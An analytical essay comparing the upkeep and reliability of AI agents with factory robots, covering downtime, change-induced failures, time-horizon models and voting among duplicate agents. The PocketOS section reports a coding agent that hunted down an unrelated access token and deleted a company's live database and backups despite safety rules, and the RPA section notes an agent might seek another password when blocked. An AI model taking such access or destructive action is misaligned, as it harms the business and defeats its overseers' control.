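Factories have recorded their downtime for decades, so there is more evidence about upkeep than about most of the other points in dispute. Robot cells stop far more often than robot makers' figures suggest, usually because of the equipment around the robot. At the chipmaker Intel, changes to working systems contributed to more than two-fifths of factory disruptions, and such changes can also disrupt an office that relies on AI agents.

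### How often robot cells stop

*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that robot makers advertise a mean time between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. At 40,000 hours, a robot running day and night would fail about once in four and a half years. But that figure covers only the robot, and a factory needs a whole cell, including clamps, sensors, conveyors and tools. In research that Sickler cites secondhand, the average cell ran for 87 minutes between stops and worked 88% of the time, which implies an average stop of about 12 minutes. Sickler's company sold software for monitoring robots, so he had a commercial reason to emphasize these stops.

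Studies of single sites also find frequent stops. *Reliability, availability and maintainability (RAM) analysis for wine packaging production line* reports about two failures per shift, with an average repair time of 24 minutes. If a shift lasts eight hours, the line is down for about 48 minutes and available about 90% of the time.

Alaka, Mpofu and colleagues (2025), in *Developing reliability centered maintenance in automotive robotic welding machines*, studied a robot cell that welds car parts for a South African supplier. They put the cell's availability at 70–72%, when the supplier needed 97%. They valued the output lost to maintenance problems over three years at about 2.28 million rand, or some 3,000 assemblies at 770 rand each. These two estimates are hard to reconcile. The cell made more than 450 assemblies a day, so the estimated loss is about a week's output, but a cell that was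 idle for more than a quarter of the time would have lost far more.

### Where the stops come from

The welding cell's fault log lists 460 faults from 2020 to 2022. The robot itself was stuck in only 50 of them, or about 11%, though the log counts faults rather than hours lost. The most common faults were problems with the water supply (95), the upkeep of the welding tips (80), the clamps (60) and the light curtain, a safety beam that stops the robot when somebody steps too close (60). Another 60 were bad welds.

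Sickler's figures are similar. He attributes 20% of stops to the robot, and only a quarter of those to broken parts such as gears and bearings. In nearly half, the robot could no longer reach the right position, for instance because something had bumped the equipment.

Short stops can add up. Adam and Rahmat (2026), in *Analysis of TC_INNEST Alarm on FANUC M-900iA Multigun Welding Robot System*, followed a robot that set off the same alarm more than ten times a shift while changing welding guns. Each alarm stopped it for one to three minutes, so it lost at least 10 to 30 minutes a shift. Resetting the controller got the robot going again, but the alarm kept coming back until technicians replaced communication cables and cleaned the inside of the controller. Rerunning an agent's failed task may likewise produce a good result without removing the cause of the failure.

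We can use the same averages to estimate roughly how many technicians a plant needs. Suppose it has 100 cells, each with an MTBF of 200 hours and a repair time of two hours. About one cell is under repair at any moment, so one technician is always busy, and covering a 168-hour week takes at least four full-time technicians. Planned maintenance adds to their workload. If the cells behaved like the ones Sickler describes, about 12 would be down at any moment, although machine operators can clear many short stops themselves.

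A plant also depends on what its technicians know. In *A report on robot reliability and safety in Canada* (Dhillon and Aleem, 2000), robot users said that manufacturers often supplied ineffective maintenance manuals.

### Why a line does worse than its machines

Many factories connect their machines in a line, with each station passing parts directly to the next. If one station fails, the others soon have nothing to work on or nowhere to put what they have made, so the whole line stops.

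Take ten stations, each with an MTBF of 200 hours and a repair time of two hours. Each station alone is 99.0% available. In every 200 hours that the line runs, each station fails once on average, and each failure stops the line for two hours. That makes 20 hours of stoppage for every 200 hours of running, so the line is available for 200 ÷ 220 of the time, or 90.9%. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, gives the general formula, which he credits to Buzacott:

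line availability = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of MTTR ÷ MTBF for all stations)

The formula assumes that a station can't fail while idle and that only one is down at a time. If idle stations could fail too, independently of one another, the ten-station line would be available 90.5% of the time, which is almost the same. The number of stations and the availability of each affect the result much more.

| Availability of each station | 10 stations | 30 stations | 100 stations |
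|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 99% | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| 97% | 76% | 52% | 24% |

In 1993, Hewlett-Packard (HP) was installing a $25 million automated system in Vancouver, Washington, to assemble the mechanisms of ink-jet printers. The design had about 100 steps, with almost no space for parts to wait between them. *Hewlett-Packard Uses Operations Research to Improve the Design of a Printer Production Line* (Burman, Gershwin and Suyematsu, 1998) reports that HP had planned for each station to work 99% of the time. When the first two sections began running, early data showed that the figure was closer to 97%, and some stations were also slower than planned.

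At 99%, the system could just about have produced the 300,000 units a month that HP wanted. If every station had performed like the early ones, two percentage points lower, it would have produced about 125,000, fewer than the roughly 200,000 that HP's existing workforce could make by hand.

Factories often summarise such losses as overall equipment effectiveness, which is the product of availability, speed as a share of the designed speed, and the share of parts that are good. A cell that is available 90% of the time, runs at 95% of its designed speed and makes 98% good parts scores 84%. HP's two lines could have made 548,000 units a month if they had never stopped or slowed, so an output of 125,000 would have meant a score of roughly 23%.

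This measure suits agents better than availability alone because it accounts for bad work. But it counts a bad part only as lost output, and an incorrect refund can cost a shop much more than a delayed one.

### What buffers change

A buffer is a space between two stations where parts can wait. When a station fails, the next one can keep working until the buffer before it is empty, and the previous one can keep working until the buffer after it is full. With unlimited buffers, the ten-station line would produce as much as its slowest station could alone, raising its effective availability from 90.9% to 99.0%.

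Real buffers take up floor space and tie up money in unfinished goods. Burman and colleagues explain that the first few spaces in a buffer help most and later ones add less and less. The length of each stop also matters. Without buffers, a station that fails every 20 hours for 12 minutes does the same harm as one that fails every 200 hours for two hours. With a small buffer, the short stops do less harm than the long ones because the next station may never run out of parts.

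The system was already under construction, so HP couldn't easily improve its stations and added buffers instead. Failures in the sections that fed the main line lasted several minutes on average, and HP gave those sections buffers that held half an hour's output. It also added three buffers of about 12 units each along the main line, and a place to store empty pallets. The changes cost $1.4 million, or about 6% of the original investment, and raised the estimated output to between 250,000 and 300,000 units a month.

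Burman and colleagues credit the work with about $280 million in extra printer sales. They had a stake in the result, since a company had been set up to sell the method and one of them worked for HP. Demand for printers exceeded supply at the time, so HP could sell every extra unit.

Offices already have a cheap buffer because emails and forms can wait in a queue. If a refund agent goes down for an hour overnight, it can catch up before most customers notice. Live conversations lack this buffer because the customer is waiting for a reply.

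Buffers don't protect against bad work, and they can make it more expensive. If a worn gripper damages parts that then sit in a buffer, the factory may make hundreds more damaged parts before the next station uses one and someone spots the damage. Similarly, an agent could misclassify a week's invoices before the accounts department opens the first one.

### Damage done by changes

People also cause downtime when they update a system that works. Intel examined the disruptions that its manufacturing software and computer systems caused in its factories, where an hour of downtime can cost millions of dollars. A change was a factor in 43% of these disruptions. It was the main type of failure in 35%, and in the other 8% it combined with a system's inability to cope when one of its parts failed.

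These figures are counts of disruptions rather than hours of downtime, and they come from one company's account of its own systems. Intel's factories are also unusually automated and were very reliable, with 99.92% uptime in 2019, or about seven hours of downtime a year. Changes may account for a smaller share of disruptions in a factory where machines break down more often.

Intel's explanation of why the changes failed applies well beyond chipmaking. Staff usually found software defects during early testing in a factory. Failures in the high-volume factories were more likely to come from an unexpected difference in configuration, where the update worked but the system wasn't set up like the one staff had tested it on. Poor checks after the change prolonged 40% of the failures that changes caused.

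Intel responded by making changes smaller and more frequent, and by automating manual steps. It also has a long-standing policy called Copy Exactly!, under which factories replicate every detail of hardware and software that might affect production. Together with other improvements, such as better protection against failed components, these measures helped halve unscheduled downtime from its 2019 level. Upkeep therefore includes making changes safely as well as repairing things that break.

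### Scripted office robots

Offices had software "robots" before they had AI agents. In robotic process automation (RPA), a script works through the same screens as a clerk. It might open an invoice, copy the total into the accounting system and press "save". The script has no parts to wear out, but it can break when somebody changes a screen, a file format or a password.

Upkeep can take considerable time even if each script rarely breaks. Suppose a company has 50 scripts, each script uses four applications, and a change to each application breaks the script once a year. The company has 200 breakdowns a year, or about four a week. If each takes three hours to diagnose, fix and test, upkeep takes 600 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job. These numbers are invented, and the true rate depends on how often a company's applications change. As with an agent's upkeep, the time doesn't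 depend on how many invoices the scripts process.

An AI agent should break less often than a script. If a supplier moves the "save" button or renames it "submit", the script may stop, while an agent can read the screen and find the button. This advantage over scripts and factory robots supports the view that upkeep will become cheaper.

But an agent may also work around an obstacle that ought to stop it. When a script can't log in, it usually fails with an error message and somebody fixes the password, whereas an agent might look for another password.

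### Keeping an agent working

An agent depends on several services, much as a station depends on the rest of its production line. The refund agent needs the model provider, the order database, the payment system and email. If each of these four is available 99.9% of the time and the agent can't work without all of them, it is available 99.6% of the time. That comes to about 35 hours of downtime a year, though for most of that time messages could wait in a queue until the agent was working again.

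Changes are harder to deal with than outages. AI companies retire old models, so the shop eventually has to move to a new one even if the old one worked well. The new model may do better on average but handle some kinds of refund differently, so the shop has to test the affected parts again, as it does after a change to its returns policy or its tools.

An agent that learns from experience adds another source of change because it alters itself. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change the agent keeps as a new version and testing it before relying on it.

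The more reliable the agent has to be, the more testing it needs. To be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of refunds wrong, the shop needs about 300 test cases without an error. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would have only a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 error-free cases. If a person spends one minute checking each result, the work grows from five hours to 50, and the shop has to repeat it after every change that could affect all refunds.

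Each extra nine of reliability therefore makes a full re-test about ten times larger. Software can do most of the comparing when the right answers are already on file, as they might be for past refunds. Tests of legal advice or market reports are much harder to automate, because two good answers may look quite different. Even the saved answers for refunds go out of date when the returns policy changes, and somebody then has to work out the right ones again.

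### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article published by IBM, recounts the incident largely by quoting the company's founder, Jeremy Crane.

The agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token (a kind of password for software) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave it full access to the company's storage, and the volume it deleted had the same name in the test system and the live one. The deletion required no confirmation and also removed the backups.

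The incident took nine seconds, but Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours later. His customers had lost reservations, new customer sign-ups and other important records.

The agent needed no repair and could have started another task at once, but the business it worked for was in trouble for more than a day. If repair time is counted until the damage is undone, PocketOS could have a 30-hour incident at most about once every three and a half years and still be 99.9% available.

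Crane had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, but they didn't prevent the deletion. A token that worked only on the test system would have blocked the command, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made recovery much faster. Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's work as carefully as they would for a junior employee but to restrict its access as if they didn't trust it. In the welding cell, too, most of the faults lay in the equipment around the robot. A better model might not have deleted the volume, but a company can limit a token without waiting for one.

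### Which factory costs carry over

Downtime itself seems to do little to slow the deployment of AI agents. Factories use robots even though whole cells may be idle a tenth of the time, and they pay for buffers, technicians and some spare capacity to cope. HP fixed most of a severe downtime problem for a small fraction of what its system had cost. Much of an agent's work can wait in a queue during an outage.

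The damage caused by changes carries over much more directly, and may be worse for agents. Intel decides when to update its factories and can make them nearly identical. An employer that rents an agent depends on the update schedules of an AI company and every supplier whose software the agent uses. The employer can often keep using one version of a model for a while, but only until the provider retires it.

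How much this slows adoption depends heavily on volume. Suppose the refund agent needs a five-hour re-test 12 times a year, or 60 hours in total. For a shop with 1,000 refunds a week, that is about four seconds per refund. For a type of case that comes up only ten times a week, it is nearly seven minutes per case, longer than the six minutes a clerk would need to handle it. Upkeep could therefore prevent agents from being used for many small, specialised tasks while barely affecting high-volume ones, unless the same tests can cover many kinds of case.

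That cost would fall sharply if agents could do the upkeep themselves, as people who expect only a brief delay predict. The software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers who fix failing systems, and should call a person only when they meet something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will often succeed, but expects that they will one day make a complex failure worse while trying to repair it. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

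Hochstein predicts this without offering data, but the PocketOS agent did something similar when it tried to fix a login problem. His worry applies mainly to repairs on live systems. An agent that re-tests another agent on saved refunds, with no access to real payments, can miss an error but can't delete anyone's records. Employers can therefore let agents do routine testing well before they let them repair the systems their business depends on.

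## How agent errors grow with task length and how fast they are falling

The best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Estimates of the task length they could handle 99% of the time range from less than one minute of human work to 23 minutes, because several curves fit the test results about equally well. Errors are falling fast on tasks that software can check, but agents do much worse on the work that staff at AI companies give them.

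### How small errors add up

In the simple case from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, an agent has the same chance, p, of getting each step right, and one wrong step spoils the task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of completing a task of n steps is

success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per step, those figures are 99%, 90% and 61%.

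This rule treats every mistake as final, but agents correct some of their own. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm, the formula becomes

success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes none of its mistakes completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, it completes the task 90% of the time, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none.

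How many mistakes an agent fixes depends largely on whether anything alerts it to them. A coding agent that misspells a function name gets an error message within seconds, but a customer-service agent that charges for the wrong number of bags may get no message at all. Two tasks with the same number of steps can therefore have very different chances of success. Late corrections also take more work, since an agent that discovers at step 80 that it misread the request at step 5 may have to redo most of what it did.

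The simple rule also fails for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks and 97% on the other half. At 100 steps, it completes 90% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. Doubling the length cuts overall success to 41%, not to the 23% (0.48 × 0.48) expected under the simple rule. The drop is smaller because nearly all the successes at 100 steps are on easy tasks, where the completion rate falls only from 90% to 82%.

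### A constant rate of failure

Researchers usually measure a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, since agents can divide the same work into steps in different ways. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model on this basis in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. If t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, then

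success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

The chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by one horizon. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 50% of 27-hour tasks, 25% of 54-hour tasks and 12.5% of 81-hour tasks. The same formula gives a robot cell's chance of running for a week without a failure, but time is measured in running hours for the cell and in hours of human work for the agent. The agent's mean time between failures would be 27 ÷ ln 2, or about 39 hours of human work.

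Turning the formula round gives the longest task that an agent can complete at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

The model predicts that an agent's 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, so an agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. It also predicts that every agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, which we can compare with test results.

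### METR's curve

METR fits a different curve, which lets success fall faster with length for some agents than for others:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The slope, β, is a number fitted to each agent's results. A higher β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate p is then

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, β is about 0.86 and the 99% horizon is about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes.

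For models from 2025, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 18%. For OpenAI's earlier o3, the figures were 92 minutes and 20 minutes, or 22%. Both ratios are well below the one-third that Ord's model predicts.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only just over one hour, METR found. That ratio is below a tenth. It makes a great difference at high success rates, as these estimates for a 27-hour agent show:

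| Success rate | Ord's model | METR's curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one | METR's curve, if it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 47 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | 1 second |

The low figures in the last column probably come partly from the shape of the curve. METR's formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve.

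METR showed the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, which brought the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon back above a fifth.

METR also tried several other curves, including the Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines whose failure rate changes over time. Ord's constant rate is a special case of this curve. The Weibull curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as METR's own formula. The choice of curve can reduce a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35% and double its 80% horizon. Any 99% horizon therefore depends heavily on the formula chosen.

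METR's formula predicts higher success rates than Ord's model on very long tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete 36% of 54-hour tasks under METR's formula, against 25% under Ord's. The higher rate helps an employer who can check the results cheaply and retry, but not one who needs each attempt to work.

METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An employer who insists on 99.9% reliability from an agent may therefore be asking for more than human staff deliver, unless someone checks the staff's work.

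### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR needed harder tasks because the best models were solving most of the old ones. The new set includes tasks that would take people much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who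 attempted the same work.

Results were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These abilities are improving too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. AI companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because software can score each attempt. Training a model to choose research directions is harder because a choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Much professional work is also slow to judge. For example, a company may not know for a year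 whether its market report was any good.

Critics have found the speed of the trend more trustworthy than the horizons. METR says that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people differ. The reanalysis couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

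The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and the results of 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but warn that difficulty may also level off or rise steeply among longer tasks, which would make future doublings unusually easy or hard.

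### From longer horizons to fewer errors

Most offices will want agents to make fewer mistakes on the same refunds, invoices and reports, not to take on steadily longer tasks. In Ord's model, an agent that can handle longer tasks also makes fewer mistakes on short ones. When a task is much shorter than the agent's horizon, the chance of failure is roughly 0.69 times the task's length divided by the horizon, so doubling the horizon halves the errors.

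Adding one nine of reliability means cutting errors to a tenth, which takes about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, each nine takes about a year. With METR's formula, it takes about 14 months if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and 20 months if it is a tenth. Under both formulas, every nine takes the same amount of time, as Karpathy's "march of nines" suggests, though his team at Tesla needed five years to add two or three nines.

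This calculation assumes that β stays the same as models improve, but there is some reason to doubt that. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon rose more than fivefold, while the 80% horizon rose only about two and a half times. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. Two models are weak evidence against this, especially since METR has shown that a few failures on easy tasks can strongly affect the 80% figure. If the 80% horizon really is lagging, agents will take on much longer tasks well before an office can stop checking their work on short ones.

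### Tasks that always work and tasks that never do

An agent with a 99% horizon of eight minutes may still be dependable on some longer tasks. METR's results for GPT-5 showed that an agent may always succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always fail on others.

Nguyen and Fithian show that this pattern is common. They looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If the chance of success depended only on the task's length and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Something about the tasks other than length makes models consistently good at some and bad at others.

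An employer can give an agent the tasks it does reliably and leave the rest to people, but identifying those tasks takes more than a handful of trials. An agent with a true success rate of 61% still has a 5% chance of succeeding on all six of the attempts METR usually runs, so a perfect record there doesn't show that the agent is ready to work alone. An office also seldom receives the same request twice. A refund agent may handle one customer's complaint correctly on every attempt and fail when the next customer describes the same problem differently.

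Task length may predict AI success even less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the time a task takes humans and AI success on questions about videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a manager can't apply one horizon to a whole office.

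### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues measured aspects of reliability that success rates and time horizons do not capture, using twelve metrics across four dimensions.

| Dimension | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts had the same result, used the same kinds of action, took them in the same order and cost about the same | Results varied in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
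| Robustness | How well agents coped with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but some were sensitive to wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched the success rate, whether it was higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two | Confidence matched success better in newer models, but didn't always separate good work from bad |
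| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the breaches were | The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare |

The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and each attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues took 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

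Rabanser and colleagues' overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out of the average so that good everyday behaviour couldn't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy climbed steadily but the overall score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. They suggest that structured customer-service work may make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure.

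The study doesn't show that agents were making nearly as many mistakes as before, because its consistency score can stay the same when mistakes fall. To measure whether repeated attempts had the same result, Rabanser and colleagues took the success rate on each task, p, calculated (2p − 1)² and averaged the values across tasks. A task that an agent always completes scores 1, and so does one that it always fails. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task scores 0.64, the same as an agent that succeeds on only 10%, even though it makes a ninth as many mistakes.

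Rabanser and colleagues chose measures like this to separate reliability from capability. An employer deciding what to leave unchecked can use the result to judge how well past attempts at a task predict the next one. The plain success rate is more useful for estimating how many refunds will go wrong.

The sensitivity to wording affects an office more directly, because an agent that passed its tests on neatly written requests could do worse once real customers start writing to it. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on five rewordings of each request that kept its meaning, much as one customer might ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan". Models differed widely in how much their success rate dropped, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better.

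The study used only one agent setup for each benchmark, so different tools and instructions might have produced different results. Princeton University's *Key Findings* adds that an agent can be reliable on open-ended reasoning but struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse.

Even stronger models have since come out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six of them did on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, including the two models in the title, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. The test measured the quality of the work, not its consistency, but it shows that a leading benchmark score doesn't guarantee acceptable office work.

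### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the work that company staff assign them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company's agents had reached the level of a "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

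OpenAI published more detailed results on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). These results are consistent with the September announcement, since agents can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of those that take two to four hours.

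In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. At 80% success, he puts the benchmark horizon at 33 times the one for OpenAI's internal work. The ratio is 41 for Google, based on figures from the published description of its model Gemini 4 Argon. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

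The benchmark horizons Naam used in this comparison are estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR didn't measure them. For the best models of 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which he calls 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

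The figure of 26.7 hours looks too high for an 80% horizon because it is almost the same as the 27 hours METR reported in November for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% one, METR's result implies only 2.7 to 5.4 hours. That is still about 13 to 27 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 18 to 36 times Google's. On these numbers, Naam is right that the gap is large, but his ratios of 133 and 177 overstate it by a factor of five or more.

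Naam lists three objections that readers have raised:

- **The ECI may be the wrong measure.** Using METR's own results instead reduces the largest ratios but leaves a wide gap.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** In that case, comparing the best model from any company with work inside OpenAI or Google is misleading. This affects the ratios of 133 and 177 more than those of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched each company's model with a benchmark estimate for the same model.
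- **Some internal tasks may be impossible.** A researcher might ask an agent to fix a problem without giving it the file it needs. METR designs its tasks to be complete and clearly specified, so this should happen much less often there.

The last objection could explain a good deal. Suppose 15% of internal requests were impossible to complete as written. An agent would then need to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. With METR's formula and a β of 0.86, the longest tasks it could complete at that rate are only about a 25th as long as its 50% horizon for possible tasks, compared with a fifth at an 80% success rate. Impossible requests would therefore make the 80% horizon look five times shorter. They would also burden employers, who have to deal with unclear requests whether or not the agent is to blame.

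Differences in timing may account for more of the gap. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take a professional who knew the background. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might take a newcomer an hour. Differences in scoring may also contribute. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software checked it, and colleagues who receive an agent's work presumably judge it as a whole too. Experts disagree about how to interpret the gap, according to Newsroom America, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

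OpenAI's results also fit poorly with a constant rate of failure. If agents complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, Ord's model predicts they would complete less than 4% of three-hour tasks, which are 15 times as long. They complete about 46% of tasks in that range. The 12-minute figure is based on Naam's estimates, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain the gap.

Length therefore seems to explain only part of the failures in real work. The rest would come from problems such as missing information, unclear requests or work that agents do badly, which can spoil a short task as easily as a long one. A manager who splits a three-hour job into 12-minute pieces might still see one piece in five fail. The difference between OpenAI's training-run checks and its inference coding suggests that choosing the right kind of work may help more than splitting up long jobs.

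## Whether spare machines and duplicate agents can make up for errors

Factories use machines that sometimes fail, and they install spares where a stoppage would be expensive. An employer can similarly give the same task to several AI agents and compare their answers, at little extra cost. But agents tend to make the same mistakes. In one large test of AI-written programs, voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent. A check that works differently from the agent, such as comparing a refund with the warehouse's records, can help much more than another agent.

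### How industry buys reliability

The simplest arrangement is a standby unit. Bloch writes in *Understanding periodic pump switching and parallel operation* that many process plants have identical pumps for the same job, most of them probably meant as spares. The reliability vendor BQR gives the example of an oil pump that fails once in three years on average and takes a week to repair. Alone, it is down for about 56 hours a year. With a standby that starts at once, pumping stops only if the second pump fails while the first is under repair. If the two fail independently, the plant loses about 20 minutes of pumping a year.

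Sharing one spare among several machines is cheaper. *Optimal number of redundancies & spares?*, a thread on an engineers' forum, discusses a pumping station that needs 1,000 horsepower. The station could have three 500-horsepower pumps and need any two, or have eleven 100-horsepower pumps and need any ten. The table assumes that every pump is as reliable as BQR's and fails independently of the others.

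| Arrangement | Extra capacity to buy | Time short of capacity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One pump, no spare | None | 56 hours |
| One pump and a standby | 100% | 20 minutes |
| Three pumps, two needed | 50% | 1 hour |
| Eleven pumps, ten needed | 10% | 19 hours |

A spare shared among ten pumps is cheaper per pump than one shared between two, but it gives less protection, because two pumps out of eleven are down together far more often than two out of three. Spares also need upkeep. Processing Magazine's *Developing a pump spare strategy to reduce asset life cycle costs* points out that somebody has to turn an idle pump's shaft and lubricate its bearings occasionally to keep it reliable.

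A standby machine helps only if something shows that the first has failed. When a machine can give a wrong answer without stopping, engineers run several at once and compare their answers, taking the majority result if there are three. If there are only two, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which, and that is enough where a safe fallback exists. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, described a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed.

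### What two-out-of-three voting achieves

Suppose three agents each have a chance p of getting a yes-or-no decision wrong, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. The majority is wrong in both cases, so

majority error = 3p² − 2p³

An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%. But some errors have a common cause, such as a badly worded policy that misleads all three agents. If c is the share of each agent's errors that come from common causes, voting can reduce only the rest:

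majority error ≈ cp + 3q² − 2q³, where q = (1 − c)p

Suppose three duplicate agents each have a 10% error rate and decide by majority vote. If half of that rate comes from errors all three make together, voting leaves those five percentage points in place and reduces the other five to 0.7. The combined error rate is about 5.7%, at three times the running cost of one agent.

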